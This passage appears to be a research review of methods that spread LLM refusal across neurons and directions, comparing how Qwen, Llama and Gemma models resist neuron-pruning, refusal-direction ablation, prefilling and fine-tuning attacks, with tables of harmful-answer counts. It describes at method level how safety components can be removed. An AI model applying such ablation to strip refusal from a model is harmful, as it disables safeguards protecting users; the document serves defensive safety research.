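Each neuron gets a Taylor score that counts only the cases where removing it should make refusal less likely. The 8,000 highest-scoring neurons, about 1.5% of those in Qwen2.5-7B, form the core set.

During retraining, each activation becomes

$$\tilde a_i = \frac{a_i\, m_i\, d_i}{0.85} ,$$

where $m_i$ is 0 for neurons in the core set and 1 for the rest, and $d_i$ is 0 with probability 0.15 and 1 otherwise, drawn afresh for every neuron and token. The mask $m$ keeps the core neurons off throughout. The dropout $d$ makes it harder for refusal to settle in a new small group, and dividing by 0.85 keeps the average activation of the remaining neurons unchanged. The researchers train only the feed-forward weights, on refusals of harmful requests and good answers to harmless ones. They then remove the mask and the dropout, so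 the finished model runs with all its neurons on.

While a neuron is masked, no gradient reaches its weights. Training should therefore leave the original refusal neurons largely unchanged and create a second route to refusal through other neurons.

An earlier method, SafeNeuron, also aims for redundancy. According to *Mask2Shield* (Ying, Xu and colleagues, 2026), it freezes the weights of the safety neurons during training but leaves the neurons active. Because the model can still use those neurons to refuse, it is less likely to develop another way to refuse during training, which may be why SafeNeuron does worse in the comparison below.

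The strongest attack in this comparison switches off every neuron that responds very differently to harmful and harmless prompts by at least one of two statistical criteria. The table shows how many harmful answers Qwen2.5-7B gave to 313 harmful requests.

| Training | Intact | After the strongest pruning |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 14 | 279 |
| SN-Tune, which strengthens the safety neurons | 16 | 273 |
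| Standard safety training on preferences | 0 | 245 |
| SafeNeuron | 0 | 183 |
| Distributed safety alignment | 0 | 9 |

Xie, Shi and colleagues checked that pruning had not ruined the model or made it refuse everything, since either would have made the count of 9 uninformative. The pruned model still answered every harmless test prompt, and its score on school mathematics problems rose from 80.7% to 81.8%. Refusal also persisted after a second round of pruning aimed at whichever neurons had become dominant.

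It is less clear that masking and dropout caused the improvement. When the researchers left out one or both but kept the rest of the training the same, the pruned models gave 21 to 38 harmful answers. Fine-tuning without the full method therefore accounts for at least 89% of the drop from 279 to 9. Using masking and dropout together does improve the result, but most of the robustness in this model comes from something simpler, possibly just training so many feed-forward weights on refusals.

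Scoring took 1.4 minutes and retraining 14.6 minutes, and the finished model needs no extra computation. However, the method largely failed in one case. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which accepts images, still gave harmful answers to 182 of 313 requests with unsafe images when intact, and to 231 after pruning.

### A ratio with zero in the denominator

The counts for Qwen2.5-7B are enough to calculate the importance of the pruned neurons as a group. Before training,

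$$\mathrm{RAW} = \frac{279/313}{14/313} = 19.9, \qquad R_1 - R_0 = \frac{279-14}{313} = 0.85 .$$

After training, the difference is $9/313 = 0.03$, but RAW would be $9/0$, which is undefined. The sample is also too small to estimate RAW precisely. Zero harmful answers out of 313 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, so RAW could be as low as 3. It could also be higher than before training. If the intact model answers one harmful request in 1,000, RAW is about 29, even though losing the neurons now adds only three percentage points to the risk.

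Ying and colleagues give examples where the ratio is defined. Their method, Mask2Shield, also masks safety neurons during training, but it uses no dropout and masks only the early part of each refusal. The table includes their results for two models under the same kind of pruning.

| Model and training | Intact | Pruned | RAW | Birnbaum importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no extra training | 14 | 279 | 19.9 | 0.85 |
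| Qwen2.5-7B, distributed safety alignment | 0 | 9 | undefined | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Mask2Shield | 6 | 35 | 5.8 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, no extra training | 5 | 270 | 54 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Mask2Shield | 1 | 44 | 44 | 0.14 |

In the larger model, the added risk from losing the neurons fell by more than four fifths, while RAW fell by less than a fifth. The added risk is again the better measure of whether training has reduced dependence.

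The attack selects its targets separately in each model, so both measures compare the most suspicious neurons before training with the most suspicious ones afterwards. That is the right comparison when the concern is an attacker who can inspect the trained model, but it doesn't show what happened to the original neurons.

The scores also vary between laboratories. Both papers report the same pruning attack on Gemma 7B without extra training, but Xie, Shi and colleagues count 62 harmful answers and Ying and colleagues count 210. That gap is nearly half of all requests, so a change of a few hundredths in such a score means little.

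### Components that the training left alone

Two other papers support *INSEP*'s call for tests that start from the trained model. *Fool's Gold* (2026) warns that evaluations of durable safety mislead unless researchers derive the attack again on the defended model. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) found that repeatedly re-estimating the refusal direction remained a challenge for every defence it evaluated.

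Both main papers include tests of this kind or tests of other kinds of component. The table converts some of them to Birnbaum importance.

| Training and model | Component removed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-closed, Llama 3 8B | Direction from average activations | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Fail-closed, Llama 3 8B | Direction found with gradients | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| Distributed, Qwen2.5-7B | Neurons, strongest pruning | 0.85 | 0.03 |
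| Distributed, Qwen2.5-7B | Refusal direction | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Distributed, Llama 3.2 3B | Neurons, strongest pruning | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| Distributed, Llama 3.2 3B | Refusal direction | 0.41 | 0.05 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, distributed safety alignment made the neurons redundant but left the refusal direction just as critical. With the direction removed, the model gave 299 harmful answers before training and 289 afterwards. The direction's importance rose slightly because the intact model had improved from 14 harmful answers to none. Xie, Shi and colleagues call their method "competitive" on this test, but that description is too favorable because the trained model still answers 92% of harmful requests when the direction is removed.

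Training gave the model backup neurons, but they evidently all act through the same direction, like pumps added to the pumping system that send their output through the same valve. The title *No Single Neuron of Failure* is accurate for this model because its single point of failure is a direction rather than a neuron.

In Llama 3.2 3B, however, the importance of the direction fell from 0.41 to 0.05, so spreading refusal over neurons can also spread it over directions. It is unknown why this happened in Llama but not in Qwen. Standard safety training reduced the number of harmful answers Llama gave without the direction from 133 to 55, and the new method reduced it to 17. In Qwen, standard training had hardly any effect.

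Fail-closed training targets directions rather than individual neurons, so the opposite test is to switch off neurons. Coalson and Hong selected neurons that matter for harmful prompts but not for harmless ones, then switched off larger and larger sets. In three of four original models, the attack success rate reached 85% when accuracy on general tests had fallen by less than 8%. After fail-closed training, accuracy fell by roughly 19% before the rate first passed 85%. In Llama 3 8B, the rate was still 78% when accuracy had fallen by nearly 25%.

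Refusal therefore now depends less on a small removable group of neurons, although the training never targeted neurons. The real improvement may be larger than the measured one, because the measure counts every response without a refusal phrase as a failure to refuse, even if the response is gibberish.

Mask2Shield went further in one small model, Llama 3.2 1B. Ying and colleagues deleted neurons in order of their safety scores, and the share of harmful answers stayed below 6% at every step. Once they had deleted 10%, a second model judged every response invalid. At least for this ranking of neurons, the model stopped producing usable text before it stopped refusing harmful requests.

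Fail-closed training was less successful against a failure that involves no component. If a response already begins with a few words of agreement, the model may continue it instead of refusing. Across five models and several lengths of opening, the training reduced harmful answers from 49.6% to 21.7%. In Llama 3 8B, however, the rate was still between 83.5% and 87.5% after training. Its new refusal mechanisms seem to have a common cause of failure, perhaps because they all act mainly on how a response starts.

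Neither main paper tests whether redundancy survives later fine-tuning. This is a serious omission because fine-tuning was the most effective kind of attack on safety training in a large benchmark cited by *Fool's Gold*.

### Five directions that do nothing

Coalson and Hong also measured how closely the states of the trained Llama 3 8B align with each of the ten directions, excluding any overlap with earlier directions. On harmful prompts, the first five had an average cosine similarity of 0.07 to 0.08, two to three times as high as on harmless prompts. The last five were at about zero. Removing a direction changes nothing if the states have no component along it, so the test that removed ten directions may in effect have removed only five.

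In a follow-up analysis, eight of the ten directions, and therefore at least three of the last five, were significantly more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. But the activity of the last five differs too little between the two kinds of prompt for them to contribute much.

Yet the model still refuses when all ten directions are removed, so something else must produce those refusals. Another direction is partly responsible. When Coalson and Hong searched the trained model again, they found a single direction whose removal led to harmful answers on 17% of requests, compared with 1% when the earlier ten were removed together. Either the new direction lies partly outside the earlier ten, or the model refuses more reliably without all ten, a condition it was trained on, than without one direction among them. The second possibility would make the system non-coherent.

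Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds pushed refusal into nonlinear mechanisms, which a search for single directions cannot capture. To see how this could happen, suppose harmful requests put a model's state on a circle of radius 2, spread evenly around it, while harmless requests put it at the centre. The model refuses whenever the state is more than 1 from the centre.

The average harmful state is then the centre, so comparing averages finds no direction, and every direction in the plane has an average similarity of zero. Removing any one direction leaves the model refusing two thirds of harmful requests, which gives that direction a Birnbaum importance of only 0.33, but removing the whole plane ends refusal completely. Refusal in this model is as concentrated as in one with a single critical direction, but ranking directions one at a time would make it look partly redundant.

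A simpler explanation for the inactive directions is that the training had already succeeded, so the later rounds had nothing useful to remove. In the published algorithm, each round searches for a direction whose removal prevents refusal in the current model while the directions from earlier rounds still work. Once training has produced good backups, no such direction exists, just as ablating one member of a redundant pair has no effect. The search may then return a direction that hardly matters.

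The neuron tests are some evidence that refusal really is spread out, since they don't depend on refusal having a linear form. They can't rule out a small set of neurons that the selection method missed, or a plane like the one in the example. A more direct test would remove all ten directions from the trained model, search again for planes as well as lines, remove whatever that search finds, and measure how many harmful requests the model then answers.
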